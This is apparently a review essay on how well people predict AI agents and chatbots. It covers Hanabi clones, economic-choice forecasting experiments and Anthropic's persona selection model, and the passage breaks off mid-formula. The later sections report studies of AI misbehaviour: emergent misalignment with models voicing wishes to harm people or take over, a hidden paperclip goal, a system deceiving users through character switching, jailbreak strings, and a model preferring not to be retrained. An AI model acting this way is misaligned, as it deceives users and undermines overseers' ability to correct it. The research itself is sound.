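Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. They try to play cards of each color in order from 1 to 5, and three wrong plays end the game. A player can spend a token to give a hint, which points out all of a partner's cards of one color or one number. Because hints are limited, experienced players agree on conventions that give a hint meaning beyond its literal content.

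Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI Agents*, measured how much players rely on such meanings. For every card played, they used the hints and the visible cards to calculate the exact chance that it would fail. They then took

convention gap = average calculated chance of failure − actual failure rate

When one AI agent played a card immediately after a color hint, 41.1% of its plays were expected to fail but only 0.8% did, a gap of 40.3 percentage points. Its partner had apparently used the hint to mean "play this". Such a gap doesn't prove there is a convention, however, because it also appears if a partner just happens to point out playable cards.

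The researchers analyzed 425 games by 155 people on a website whose community publishes and teaches a system of conventions. These players had an overall gap of 26.2 points. The researchers compared them with agents at five levels of training. Agents at level 1 learned to take hints literally, and those at each later level could read more into them. The gap rose from 1.6 points at level 1 to 21.7 at level 5. Level 5 agents had a smaller gap than the people but averaged more points per game (24.2 compared with 18.5), so a larger gap doesn't mean stronger play.

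People and the level 5 agent used the common color-hint convention about equally well. But people also used hints about one card to tell a partner to play a different one, which the community calls a finesse. In the clearest cases, a player received a color hint about one card and immediately played another that had received no hints. Based on the literal content of the hints alone, 69.6% of these plays should have failed, but only 5.7% did.

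### What the clones kept

Fukushima and Puphal trained a clone on 1,700 human games from the same community to test whether imitation preserves these conventions. As a control, they trained an otherwise identical clone on the same amount of play by the level 5 agent. Before training, they registered the prediction that the clone trained on human games would keep the common color-hint convention but lose the finesse.

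Neither clone could play sensibly with a copy of itself. The human clone scored zero in every such game. The researchers therefore paired each clone with the level 5 agent for 500 games and analyzed only the clone's plays. These are the convention gaps, in percentage points:

| Situation | People | Level 5 agent | Clone of people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Newest card, just after a color hint about it | 51 to 52 | 56.8 | 59.9 |
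| Just after a color hint about another card | 61.3 | 13.7 | −5.7 |
| Just after a number hint about another card | 41.1 | 10.3 | −8.1 |
| Newest card, with no hint about it | 48.8 | 23.5 | −32.0 |
| Older card, with no hint about it | 43.2 | 18.3 | −17.6 |

The clone followed the common convention, but so did the level 5 agent, which had never trained on human games. The clone showed none of people's advantage in the situation where they differed most from the AI agents, which was playing a new card without a hint. These plays failed 95.5% of the time, compared with roughly 64% if hints had only their literal meaning. The 95.5% figure comes from few plays, but even allowing for that uncertainty, the clone succeeded far less often than people did.

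The most likely cause is that the clone was trained on too few examples of people playing unhinted cards. Frequent situations dominate a clone's training, and these plays made up less than 2% of the human games. The control clone preserved most of the level 5 agent's pattern of conventions, so the method can copy conventions that appear often enough. Clones of the level 5 agent also copied it more closely when trained on more games, up to 20,000.

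The choice of test partner leaves some doubt about how much the clone lost. The level 5 agent seldom uses hints to point to other cards, so a person who read its hints as finesses might also play the wrong card and fail. The control clone did better with the same partner, but it had learned from an agent that rarely makes such plays, so the comparison doesn't remove the doubt. A fairer test would pair the human clone with someone who knows the conventions. The researchers interpret the results to mean that the clone kept the habit of playing unhinted cards but didn't learn when a partner's hint calls for it, and they may be right.

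Either way, a person who assumed that the clone played like an experienced human would misjudge it. She might give a hint about one card and expect the clone to play another. If it played a card that no one had hinted at, she might take this for a clever response to her hint, when it was probably a mistake. An overseer would have the same problem, because she would see little reason to step in when an error looked like a familiar human technique.

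This would barely show in an average score. Hints that point to another card preceded about 2% of the plays in the games used for cloning. Even if the clone got all of these plays wrong and copied the rest perfectly, it would still match people on about 98% of plays. The human players on the website made such plays more often, but still less than once per game on average.

These results apply to fairly small clones. Fukushima and Puphal did not test AH2AC2, a well-known set of agents that stand in for human Hanabi players. Those agents learned from 147,621 human games and then improved through self-play that kept them close to the human data, and they may still use the rarer conventions. The human results also describe players who had studied a system of conventions, so a casual player might be just as surprised by a finesse as by the clone's mistakes.

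Deliberately removing a convention is harder than losing one by accident. When the researchers blocked the level 5 agent from playing a card immediately after a color hint, its average score fell by 2.0 points, but it made many of the blocked plays a turn later. When they blocked it from playing such cards until it had further hints, the score fell by 5.8 points. If engineers remove a habit that confuses people, the agent may therefore follow the same convention in another way, which people would then have to learn.

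### Rules instead of recordings

People may find an agent with explicit rules easier to work with than one that has learned its own strategy. In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021) had 29 people play Hanabi with a rule-based agent, SmartBot, and with a learned agent designed to cooperate with unfamiliar partners. The teams' scores did not differ significantly, but people clearly preferred SmartBot on nearly every measure of how they felt about their partner.

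SmartBot followed hand-written rules, and the learned agent had not trained on human games. The result shows that an agent can seem a better partner without learning from human play or scoring more points, but it doesn't show whether people would prefer a clone to either agent. SmartBot's fixed rules might also help people predict its moves, but the partner ratings didn't test this.

*Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human–AI coordination* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that designers can also learn rules from people without copying everything they do. In its road-crossing game, one player controls a pedestrian and the other a vehicle, and both want to cross first. Players lose points for changing speed and many more for colliding. The researchers recorded 3,456 encounters between people and compared the good ones with the bad.

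In the best encounters, one player held a steady speed while the other accelerated through, so it was soon clear who would go first. The researchers measured this clarity with a neural network that estimated the probabilities of the pedestrian crossing first, the vehicle crossing first, or a collision. The entropy of these estimates fell quickly in the best encounters and stayed high until late in those that ended in a collision.

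They then instructed a language model to make the outcome clear early, to complement the other player's willingness to yield, and to respect whoever had the advantage. A smaller, faster model learned to copy its decisions and played against people in real time. The combined score was 43% higher than in the earlier games between two people.

The researchers also trained four agents to imitate the recorded players, and none matched the agent with explicit rules when the agents played each other. The imitator trained only on the best encounters did worse than those also trained on poorer ones, probably because it had no examples of how to recover when both players tried to go first. None of the imitators played against people. The network's forecasts of the outcome may also differ from what a player can foresee. The rule-based agent also had rules about fairness and priority, so predictability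 alone can't explain its success with people.

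## Experiments on what people expect language models to do

Unlike a chess clone, which learns from records of one game, a language model learns from text that people wrote about almost everything. Its answers often read like a person's, so users might reasonably predict what it will do by asking what a person would do. Several groups of economists have tested how well that works. Most of their experiments collected people's forecasts and checked them against what the model did, whereas the cooking-game studies asked players how predictable their partners seemed.

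Much stronger models have replaced the ones in these experiments, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. How people went about predicting the older models now matters more than how far those models differed from people.

### Predicting a chatbot's economic choices

*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2026) reports an experiment from January 2025 in which 300 people in the United States made choices in nine economic problems with small sums of real money at stake. The participants then predicted what an AI chatbot would choose, on average, in the same problems on behalf of a busy user. They saw the chatbot's instructions but did not know that it was GPT-4o. Each prediction within 10% of the chatbot's average earned them ten cents.

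In one problem, a version of the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate. They get 80 tokens each if both cooperate and 70 each if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player gets 60 and the other gets 90. People cooperated 57% of the time and predicted that the model would cooperate 51% of the time. The model cooperated 10% of the time.

To summarize such results, He and colleagues compare the average prediction P with the average human choice H and the model's average choice M:

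relative accuracy = |P − H| / (|P − H| + |P − M|)

The score is 0 if people predict exactly what people do, and 1 if they predict exactly what the model does. For the prisoner's dilemma it is 6.2 / (6.2 + 41.1) = 0.13. Across the nine problems it ranged from 0.08 to 0.20. These are five of them:

| Problem | People chose | People predicted | GPT-4o chose | Relative accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
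| Tokens bet out of 100, with a 35% chance of tripling them | 32.0 | 36.5 | 11.8 | 0.15 |
| Tokens given to a stranger out of 100 | 27.3 | 31.7 | 48.9 | 0.20 |
| The same, but the stranger gets double | 28.9 | 32.6 | 64.0 | 0.11 |
| Rate of cooperation | 57.3% | 51.2% | 10.1% | 0.13 |
| Guess at two-thirds of the average guess | 50.7 | 48.6 | 24.1 | 0.08 |

The measure ignores whether participants' predictions differ from human behavior in the right direction, so it can slightly overstate their accuracy. In the betting problem, participants expected the model to bet more than people do, but it bet far less, and they still scored 0.15. In the other eight problems, their predictions differed from human behavior in the right direction, but by much too little.

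### Predicting that the model will choose as you would

People's predictions also leaned toward their own choices. He and colleagues estimate that people who had cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma expected the model to cooperate about 58% of the time, compared with about 43% for those who had defected. In the gift problems, if one participant gave ten tokens more than another, their prediction of the model's gift was typically three and a half to five tokens higher.

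He and colleagues call this self-projection, and separate it from the tendency to expect average human behavior:

prediction = H + r × (M − H) + ρ × (own choice − H)

The relative accuracy score estimates r, and ρ measures self-projection. A perfect forecaster has r = 1 and ρ = 0. In every problem except the prisoner's dilemma, where it was 0.15, ρ was between 0.35 and 0.49. The model had the same instructions whoever was predicting it, so a participant's own generosity was no evidence of how generous the model would be.

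When predicting the model's choices, participants might simply have repeated the answers they had just given. To check, the researchers also asked them to predict a tenth problem they hadn't faced themselves: how many of 200 tokens the model would give away. More generous participants again predicted more generosity, while participants' bets in the other problems were much less closely related to this prediction. This rules out plain repetition, although someone could have doubled the amount they remembered giving out of 100.

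In September 2025, a second sample of 300 people made the same choices and predicted what other participants would do. On average, they predicted a cooperation rate of 56% (the true rate was 55%) and a gift of 24 tokens out of 100 (the true average was 20). Across all nine problems, scaled from 0 to 100, their average prediction missed other people's choices by about 2 points, while the first sample's had missed GPT-4o's by about 25. The two samples differed in age and took part eight months apart, but these differences are very unlikely to explain such a large gap.

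So people do start with a good model of other people, as the case for imitation assumes, but only of the average person. Participants projected themselves onto other people about as strongly as onto the chatbot. Generous participants therefore expected too much generosity and stingy ones too little, and these errors largely cancelled out in the group's average. An overseer working alone has no one else's predictions to offset their own errors.

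Experience with AI made no clear difference. Neither people who used generative AI at least two days a week nor those who paid for a subscription predicted GPT-4o more accurately than others or projected their own choices onto it significantly less. But using a chatbot to write emails doesn't show people how it plays the prisoner's dilemma, and participants got no feedback on their predictions. People who watched the robot Pepper corrected much of their error after a single observation, and these participants might have done the same if they had seen GPT-4o's choices.

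About a tenth of the participants copied text from the page during the experiment, possibly to ask a chatbot the question. Their errors were around 15% smaller. Asking a model what it would do may predict its behavior better than thinking about people does, at least for questions this simple.

### Four models, four kinds of behavior

The researchers also gave the problems to three other models. GPT-4o-mini cooperated 93% of the time, Gemini 1.5 Flash 50% and Gemini 1.5 Pro never. Flash gave a stranger none of 100 tokens, and Pro gave 89. In some problems, the models differed from one another more than GPT-4o differed from people.

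The prediction of 51% cooperation was far off for GPT-4o but almost perfect for Flash. Participants didn't know which model they were predicting, so this was luck. Across the three additional models and nine problems, the average prediction was closer to the model's behavior than to people's in only five of the 27 cases, all involving the two smaller models.

These figures describe quick answers, because He and colleagues prompted the models to state a choice immediately, without reasoning first. A model that reasons at length might choose differently. The researchers expect newer models may come closer to what people imagine, which would raise r. But they expect self-projection to last, because people with different preferences will make different predictions about the same model however it behaves.

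### Where people expect mistakes

The economic problems had no correct answers, but Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, asked people to forecast whether a model would get a question right. They collected 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test and measured each problem's difficulty for people by the share who got it wrong. GPT-3.5, in the version of ChatGPT available in August 2023, solved 82% of the problems. It failed about a fifth of the time whether people found a problem easy or hard.

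Another 911 people each tried ten of the problems and estimated the percentage chance that ChatGPT had solved each one. A further 222 did the same for a randomly chosen person. The forecasts for ChatGPT averaged 80%, which is close to its true success rate. They fell from around 90% on the easiest problems to 65% on the hardest, even though ChatGPT failed just as often on the easy ones. People therefore had a poor idea of which problems it would fail on. An overseer with these beliefs would check the hard problems and accept ChatGPT's answers to the easy ones without checking them.

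Participants seem to have treated ChatGPT much like a person who is very good at math. As problems got harder, their forecasts fell about half as steeply for ChatGPT as for a random person, which could mean that they were only partly treating it as human. But Dreyfuss and Raux found that the two slopes were nearly the same among the tenth of participants who were most optimistic about the random person.

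They also learned from its results as they would from a person's. Suppose a strong student solves 95% of easy problems and 60% of hard ones, while a weak student solves 70% and 20%. A teacher who thinks a new student is equally likely to be either should revise the probability that the student is strong as follows:

| Result | Probability that the student is strong |
| --- | --- |
| Fails an easy problem | 14% |
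| Fails a hard problem | 33% |
| Solves an easy problem | 58% |
| Solves a hard problem | 75% |

Participants who saw one of ChatGPT's results followed this pattern, lowering their expectations more after it failed an easy problem than a hard one, and raising them more after it solved a hard problem than an easy one. That is sound reasoning about students, but in this set of problems, a question's difficulty did not predict whether ChatGPT would answer it correctly.

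### Morgan and the black box

The next experiment is the most relevant to humanlike design, because the researchers varied how human the AI seemed while keeping its performance the same. Participants decided whether people or the AI should solve each of two kinds of problem, grade-school and high-school. People solved 78% of the grade-school problems and 23% of the high-school ones, while the AI solved 66% of each, so the best plan was to give the grade-school problems to people and the high-school problems to the AI.

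Dreyfuss and Raux introduced the AI to 59 participants as "Morgan", with a humanlike logo, descriptions in the active voice and answers that appeared as if someone were typing them. Another 58 read about a "black box", described in the passive voice and without human references. Everyone then assigned 60 practice problems, one at a time, to either the AI or a person, and saw whether their pick succeeded. At the end they chose who should solve ten more problems of each kind.

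| Final choice | Morgan | Black box |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI for both kinds (over-adoption) | 34% | 15% |
| AI for high-school problems only (the best choice) | 55% | 73% |

Projection explains why someone would use the AI for every problem. If they see it beat people on hard problems, and assume that the same problems are hard for people and AI, they will conclude that it is more able than people and should beat them on easy problems too. In this case, the mistake lowered the expected score only from 14.4 correct answers out of 20, under the best plan, to 13.2. It would matter more if one of the easy problems were important.

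Participants' stated beliefs fit the same explanation. After practice, those who expected Morgan to do well on one kind of problem tended to expect it to do well on the other. With the black box, the two expectations were unrelated.

The finding about the best choice is less certain than the finding about over-adoption. An earlier sample of 309 people also over-adopted less with the black box but did not make the best choice more often. Dreyfuss and Raux found signs that many of them had misjudged which problems people find hard, so they labeled the two kinds of problems by school level and ran the experiment again. The difference between 55% and 73% comes only from this second, smaller sample.

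The two presentations differed in several ways, so the experiment doesn't show whether removing a name or a logo would be enough to reduce over-adoption. "Black box" suggests something nobody understands, and it lowered people's expectations before they had seen any results. The difference in over-adoption remained after the researchers adjusted for those expectations. The experiment does show that people can make worse use of the same record of successes and failures when the machine seems more human, apart from any general effect on trust.

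### Mistakes that look human

Projection can also make people give up on a useful system. Dreyfuss and Raux worked with Dewey, a chatbot on a parenting website that matches each question to an answer from a set checked by people. When Dewey makes a mistake, it gives a sound answer to a different question. A parent who asks which brand of car seat to buy might get advice on where in the car to install one, or a discussion of baby food brands. Neither answer helps, but a person would be more likely to make the first mistake.

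The researchers found five pairs of real conversations in which parents had rated both answers as equally useless but one as a more reasonable misunderstanding. Another 905 people, who were parents or hoped to become parents, then saw three useful answers followed by two useless ones. About half saw the more reasonable misunderstandings, and the rest saw the less reasonable ones.

Participants' expectations of Dewey's accuracy dropped 80% more after the unreasonable mistakes than after the reasonable ones, and their trust dropped 75% more. When they could choose a link to either the chatbot or a collection of articles, 49% of those who saw reasonable mistakes chose the chatbot, compared with 39% of those who saw unreasonable ones. In the following three weeks, 3.3% of those who saw reasonable mistakes (about 15 people) used the chatbot, compared with 1.3% of those who saw unreasonable ones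 (about 6).

Dreyfuss and Raux argue that the parents overreacted, because Dewey measures similarity between texts in its own way and an odd mistake doesn't make it a bad chatbot. They report that users found most of its answers very useful. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns against this kind of error, dismissing an ability because a model doesn't show it in a recognizably human way. It also warns against reading human tendencies into models too easily.

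The result also implies a risk for oversight. A developer could keep users' trust by making a system's mistakes look more human without making them rarer. Overseers would then have less reason to look closely at answers that were just as useless.

### Guessing from one answer to the next

People rarely see a model attempt the exact task they want to give it, so they generalize from what they have seen it do. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 examples of such generalizations, using questions from 79 tasks that ranged from law to logic puzzles. Respondents estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer one question correctly, saw how it had answered another, and could then revise their estimate.

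For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, such as one about a sitcom and one about arithmetic, people did not change their estimate for the second question after seeing an answer to the first. When they did revise their estimates, they did so consistently enough that a small language model could learn the pattern. Given one pair for which most people had changed their estimates and one for which they had not, the model could tell which was which about 81% of the time.

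The pattern often led people to make wrong predictions. People who saw Llama 2, an open model from Meta, correctly calculate a figure in economics became more confident that it could do basic arithmetic, but it then failed an arithmetic problem. In another case, it kept track of players swapping positions on a soccer team but failed on an almost identical question.

Vafa and colleagues point out that a stronger model can therefore serve its users worse. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and its user realizes this. A second model can do arithmetic and advanced calculus but not elementary calculus. Its user sees the advanced answers, assumes it can do all of mathematics, and gives it elementary calculus problems too. The second model then gets a larger share of its user's problems wrong than the first.

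To see whether this happens, the researchers used their small model as a stand-in for people and compared its expectations with the answers of eight language models. GPT-4 matched expectations best, scoring 0.569 out of 1, when confidence in a right answer and doubt about a wrong one counted equally. When doubt about wrong answers counted 99 times as much, as it might for someone seeking medical advice, GPT-4 came last with 0.379, and Alpaca, a much weaker model, came first with 0.392.

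That reversal is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the two scores differ by only 0.013, they rest on 500 sampled pairs of questions, and the forecasts for these models came from a simulated observer rather than from people. It is more informative that all the scores are low. When mistakes count this heavily, the score is roughly the observer's average doubt on questions that the model got wrong. A score below 0.4 therefore means that, for every model, the observer was on average about 60% confident in the wrong answers.

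### When people expect a machine to be more rational

People don't always expect a language model to act like a person. In early 2023, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues had 203 online workers answer trivia questions in sets of 12 and estimate how well a partner had done (*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, 2023). Workers who got no feedback thought an AI partner would beat them by 3.0 questions per set and a human partner by 0.8. Feedback removed most of this difference, but even after 16 sets, people rated accurate AI partners about 0.6 questions higher than equally accurate human partners.

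In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025) studied a guessing game with 72 students. Three players each pick a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins £3. If everyone picked at random, the average would be about 50, so a player might pick 33. If the others think of that too, 22 is better, and players who all carried this reasoning to the end would pick 0.

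The students picked 29 on average against two other students and 23 against ChatGPT and Claude. The number who picked 0 rose from three to eleven. Six of those eleven explained that the models could reason their way to 0. Four expected the models to cooperate so that all the players could share the prize, although players gain nothing by cooperating in this game. Both models had picked 50.

The students expected the models to be more rational than people, but the models were less rational. The students had no chance to notice this while they played. Any number below 50, including 0, wins against two opponents who pick 50, so a student could keep winning while being wrong about the models.

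The difference between 29 and 23 may partly reflect practice, because the students always played against the models after playing against each other. When Barak and Costa-Gomes left out the session in which the human version of this game came first, the difference shrank to 4 points and was no longer statistically significant. The students' numbers are also only indirect evidence of what they expected.

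He and colleagues used nearly the same game, but their participants made the opposite mistake. They expected the chatbot to pick 49, about what people picked, but GPT-4o picked 24 on average. The two experiments used different groups of players and different models, and Barak and Costa-Gomes also let their models explain their thinking before they picked. Expecting the model to be more rational than a person would have improved predictions in one experiment and worsened them in the other.

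In Jiang, Yang and colleagues' *When Trust Collides* (2025), 30 people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas against GPT-4 Turbo, which the researchers introduced as a person in one session, as a program with fixed rules in another and as a language model in the third. The label changed how much people cooperated, even though the agent was the same. The researchers did not ask participants for predictions, so the result does not show that people predicted the agent better under any of the labels.

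### Whether closer imitation would make projection accurate

He and colleagues' second sample suggests that if a language model chose as the average person does, people's average forecast of its choices would be almost right. Self-projection would still bias individual forecasts toward the forecaster's own choices. In one problem, people gave away an average of 27 tokens out of 100. At the strength of self-projection measured in that problem, someone who gave nothing would expect such a model to give only about 18.

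A model that copied its own user would probably not solve this, according to He and colleagues, because people also project their current tastes onto their own future choices. Someone who fills in her preferences when she is feeling generous may be surprised by what the model does with her money a month later.

The Morgan experiment shows how much humanlike mistakes could reduce performance. A machine that found the same problems hard as people do would have solved 78% of the grade-school problems and 23% of the high-school ones. Everyone could have predicted it, but it would have been no more useful than another person. Out of 20 problems, it would have got about 10 right, compared with 14 for people and the AI sharing the work well.

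Nobody seems to have repeated these forecasting experiments with models from 2026. There is newer evidence on whether recent models behave enough like people for projection to work, and it varies by task.

In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), 142 people and 46 models answered questions about everyday cause and effect. One model, gemma-4-12b, did badly on much the same categories of question as people did, with a correlation of 0.89. Anyone who assumed that it would struggle where people do would have predicted its performance well. But it was the closest match to people among the 46 models, so the others should fit less closely. *SciPredict* (2026) also gives some support to using human difficulty to predict models. When models predicted the results of scientific experiments, experts' difficulty ratings predicted where the models would succeed better than the models' own ratings did.

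The result is the opposite for judgments about persuasion. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) compared how people and eight models judged whether an argument should change someone's mind. GPT-5.5 agreed with people most, but scored only 0.178 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. The models agreed much more with one another. For this task, someone who knew one model well could probably predict another model better than someone who knew only people could.

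Even if a model's answers closely match people's, the match may not hold on new questions, and *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) argues that it may not hold when questions are reworded. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) warns researchers that similar answers can lead them to expect a model to generalize as people do. A model that imitated people better on everyday questions would give its users more reason to make the same mistake.

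He and colleagues show mathematically that people can end up worse off when an AI's choices move closer to their own. In their model, a user can delegate a decision, study it herself, which takes effort, or fall back on a default. Her loss is the squared distance between the action taken and the one she would want. Suppose the default gives an average loss of 1, and the AI's choice is always 2.1 away from hers, a loss of 4.41. If she expects only half that distance, she predicts a loss of 1.10 and doesn't delegate. Developers then improve the AI so that its choice is 1.9 away. Still expecting half the true distance, she now predicts a loss of 0.90. She delegates if the effort of studying the decision would count as a larger loss than that, and she loses 3.61. Someone who knew the true distances would not have delegated to either version.

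The example depends on her misjudging the distance by a fixed proportion and on the AI remaining worse than the default. If the distance fell below 1, delegating would be better than the default, although she would still delegate too often. Imitation is therefore safest when it is very close, and users who already think the machine is like them gain least from a small improvement.

A model might also become easier to predict by acting consistently on its own beliefs, whether or not they resemble a person's. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) tested whether an observer could infer a model's beliefs from some of its decisions and use those beliefs to predict the rest. The predictions were much better for the more capable models. The observer was a statistical procedure that learned from many decisions, so the result doesn't show that a person could do the same after a few conversations.

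## Forecasting language models by treating them as human characters

In the economic experiments, people predicted a chatbot's behavior by thinking of the average person or of themselves. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, suggests thinking of a particular character instead. It argues that a chatbot's behavior comes largely from a character that the underlying language model has learned to play. If this is right, someone who understands that character's beliefs and goals can forecast what the chatbot will do in situations where nobody has tested it.

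### How a text predictor comes to play a character

Developers first train a language model to predict how text continues, a stage called pretraining. Much of the text is by or about people, so predicting it well requires some model of what people want and believe. Marks and colleagues give the example of a story in which Linda asks David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. To continue the story plausibly, the model has to track David's ambitions and what Linda doesn't know. From many such texts it learns to simulate a wide range of characters, or personas, including real people, fictional villains and robots from films.

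Developers then present the model with dialogues between a user and an "Assistant" and have it write the Assistant's side. In this later stage, post-training, they strengthen helpful and accurate responses and weaken harmful ones. Marks and colleagues think this mainly refines the model's picture of who the Assistant is. Each training example works like evidence. If the Assistant gives answer y to request x, then

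P(character | x, y) ∝ P(character) × P(y | x, character)

so characters who would plausibly give that answer become more probable. Marks and colleagues offer this as a rough picture, and they think the strict version, in which training does nothing else, is too strong.

The forecaster asks what sort of character training has produced and what that character would do next. For example, Marks and colleagues infer from Claude's reluctance to answer harmful questions that it would also prefer not to be retrained to answer them. The character need not resemble the average person or the forecaster, so this method can avoid the self-projection that misled people in the economic experiments. The method also attributes a psychology only to the Assistant, not to the language model that writes its lines, just as a theatergoer can discuss Hamlet's motives without attributing them to the actor.

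### Evidence that a character is at work

Chatbots sometimes describe themselves as human. Claude Sonnet 4.5 referred to "our ancestors" and "our bodies" when explaining why humans crave sugar, and a Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer that it was wearing a navy blue blazer. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon, and its reasoning tended to get worse when it did. Developers had little reason to train models to behave in these ways, but the behavior makes sense if the models draw on human characters.

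Language models also draw on characters who aren't human. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a sentence about hiding a secret goal, the model wrote that the goal was to make paperclips, a stock example in writing about AI takeover. Someone who considered only what a person would do would be unlikely to predict this, so a forecaster needs to know the stories in the training data as well as human psychology.

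Other evidence comes from models' internal activity. Researchers can break this activity into features, many of which correspond to recognizable concepts. Most of these features change little during post-training, and in one comparison fewer than 1% were specific to the post-trained model. Strengthening a feature that is active when people in the pretraining text are sarcastic or sycophantic makes the Assistant behave that way. Marks and colleagues caution that features reused from pretraining may be easier to interpret than new ones, in which case researchers would mostly find evidence that supports the theory.

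Models can also take on traits they have only read about. In one experiment, researchers trained a model on many versions of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although its training included no examples of it doing so.

### What the character leaves out

Some chatbot behavior doesn't fit any plausible character. Models have stated that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed it in its reasoning, answered "No", and then corrected itself. Certain strings of near-nonsense can make a model comply with requests it would normally refuse.

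Marks and colleagues attribute these cases to the language model's limits. An author who doesn't know the boiling point of water will write a scientist who gets it wrong, and the mistake isn't evidence about the scientist's personality. This is a reasonable defense of the theory, but it doesn't help an overseer much. She may be able to predict what a chatbot will try to do from the character it plays, but to predict where it will fail, she has to study the language model itself.

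A bigger uncertainty is whether anything besides the character pursues goals. At one extreme, the language model is an alien agent that only plays the Assistant and might one day stop. At the other, it is like an operating system, which runs the character but has no aims of its own. Marks and colleagues also describe a middle possibility, in which a simple mechanism switches among characters. Suppose a model can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, or Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. If developers train it to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics, it might learn to play Bob whenever the subject comes up. Bob doesn't know about them, so neither character lies, yet the system as a whole deceives its user. An overseer who had correctly judged Alice to be honest would not expect this.

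In one test, Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user flips a coin to decide between two tasks. Heads meant a probability problem about dice, and tails meant a program for poisoning a city's water. The model had to continue the user's message, and it wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Before post-training, the model usually gave the two outcomes about equal chances across many versions of the test. The Assistant's preferences had somehow spread to text the Assistant wasn't supposed to be writing. Each of the rival views can explain this result, so it doesn't settle which is right.

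Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is, and they expect that much more post-training could create goals outside any character. They write that its predictions did not seem to get worse during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they base this on their impression from using the models and do not report a score.

### Emergent misalignment before and after the fact

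In 2025, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues reported that a model trained to write insecure code also began to express desires to harm people or take over the world. They called this emergent misalignment. Other researchers later produced it by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations.

According to the character account, the training makes a malicious Assistant more probable because someone who slips security flaws into another person's code is more likely than most to be malicious. The account also explains why the effect goes away when the user explicitly asks for insecure code, since writing it is then merely helpful. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches the child to act rather than to bully.

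But explaining the result afterward is much easier than predicting it. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit, Evans said that the team had run a small survey asking people to predict the result before they learned it, and that respondents did not expect it. He also knew of no theory that had predicted it, even though researchers had been describing language models as simulators of characters since at least 2022. The interview gives no figures for the survey, and we don't know whether any respondents reasoned about characters.

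An example shows why such a forecast is difficult. Suppose a model initially treats careless programmers as 30 times more common than malicious ones. If a malicious programmer would leave a flaw in 90% of these answers and a careless one in 30%, each flawed answer triples the odds of malice. After four flawed answers, malice is the more likely explanation, by 81 to 30. If the careless programmer would also leave a flaw 90% of the time, carelessness stays 30 times more likely however many examples the model sees.

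Even then, training makes malice more probable, because a competent and honest programmer would rarely leave the flaw. The character account therefore predicts that the model will get somewhat worse. But the change could be anywhere from trivial to alarming, depending on percentages that nobody had estimated in advance.

Some training data are even harder to interpret this way. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, repeated an earlier experiment by training a small Llama model on answers that expressed unpopular aesthetic tastes. Afterward, 5.9% of its coherent responses to unrelated questions counted as misaligned. Few people would have predicted harmful answers from odd tastes, even if one could say that such tastes suggest a contrarian or sarcastic character. Gupta and colleagues suspect that training on almost any unusual material may weaken a model's earlier safety training.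 They also found that the measured rate of misalignment in the same set of responses ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%, depending on which AI model did the scoring and how it treated borderline cases, so a forecast of a few percent would be hard to check.

### Scoring predictions made before training

In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a test of more than 5,000 questions about 17 models, 32 sets of training data and 16 kinds of misbehavior, such as deception and sycophancy. Each question asks how likely it is that training a given model on given data will significantly increase one kind of misbehavior. The researchers then trained the models and measured how often they chose the bad option in multiple-choice questions.

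The reported score, AUROC, is the chance that a forecaster gives a higher probability to a random case where misbehavior increased than to one where it didn't. Guessing scores 0.5. Leading language models that read 100 of the training examples scored between 0.48 and 0.65. Models that forecast their own behavior scored 0.45, but they were weaker models than the other forecasters, so their low score may reflect general ability more than poor self-knowledge.

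The best method scored 0.80. In this method, one AI system inspects the data, and another rates how coherently the data push the model toward each of the 16 kinds of misbehavior, as a trait it would adopt rather than as scattered noise. A simple formula combines these ratings with how often each kind of misbehavior appeared in past experiments and how often the model showed it before training. The formula relies heavily on the highest of the 16 ratings, which measures how strongly the data push the model toward any bad trait. Chen and colleagues included this rating because earlier research had linked emergent misalignment to a broad misaligned persona, so the idea of treating the model as a character contributed to the forecasts.

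But the idea had to be combined with past results. The method's average Brier score was 0.134, where lower is better. Misbehavior increased in about 22% of the test cases, so always answering "22%" would have scored about 0.172. When GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading language model, received the same ratings and rates but had to combine them itself, it ranked the cases by risk almost as well (0.785), but its probabilities were less accurate than always answering "22%", with a Brier score of 0.206. The experiment had no human forecasters, so it doesn't measure how well a person would do by reasoning about the character.

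Once training has begun, researchers can also forecast how far a bad habit will spread. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five models to give unsafe or sycophantic answers on one topic and tested them on others. The two rates followed a line:

Φ⁻¹(rate on the new topic) ≈ α + β Φ⁻¹(rate on the trained topic)

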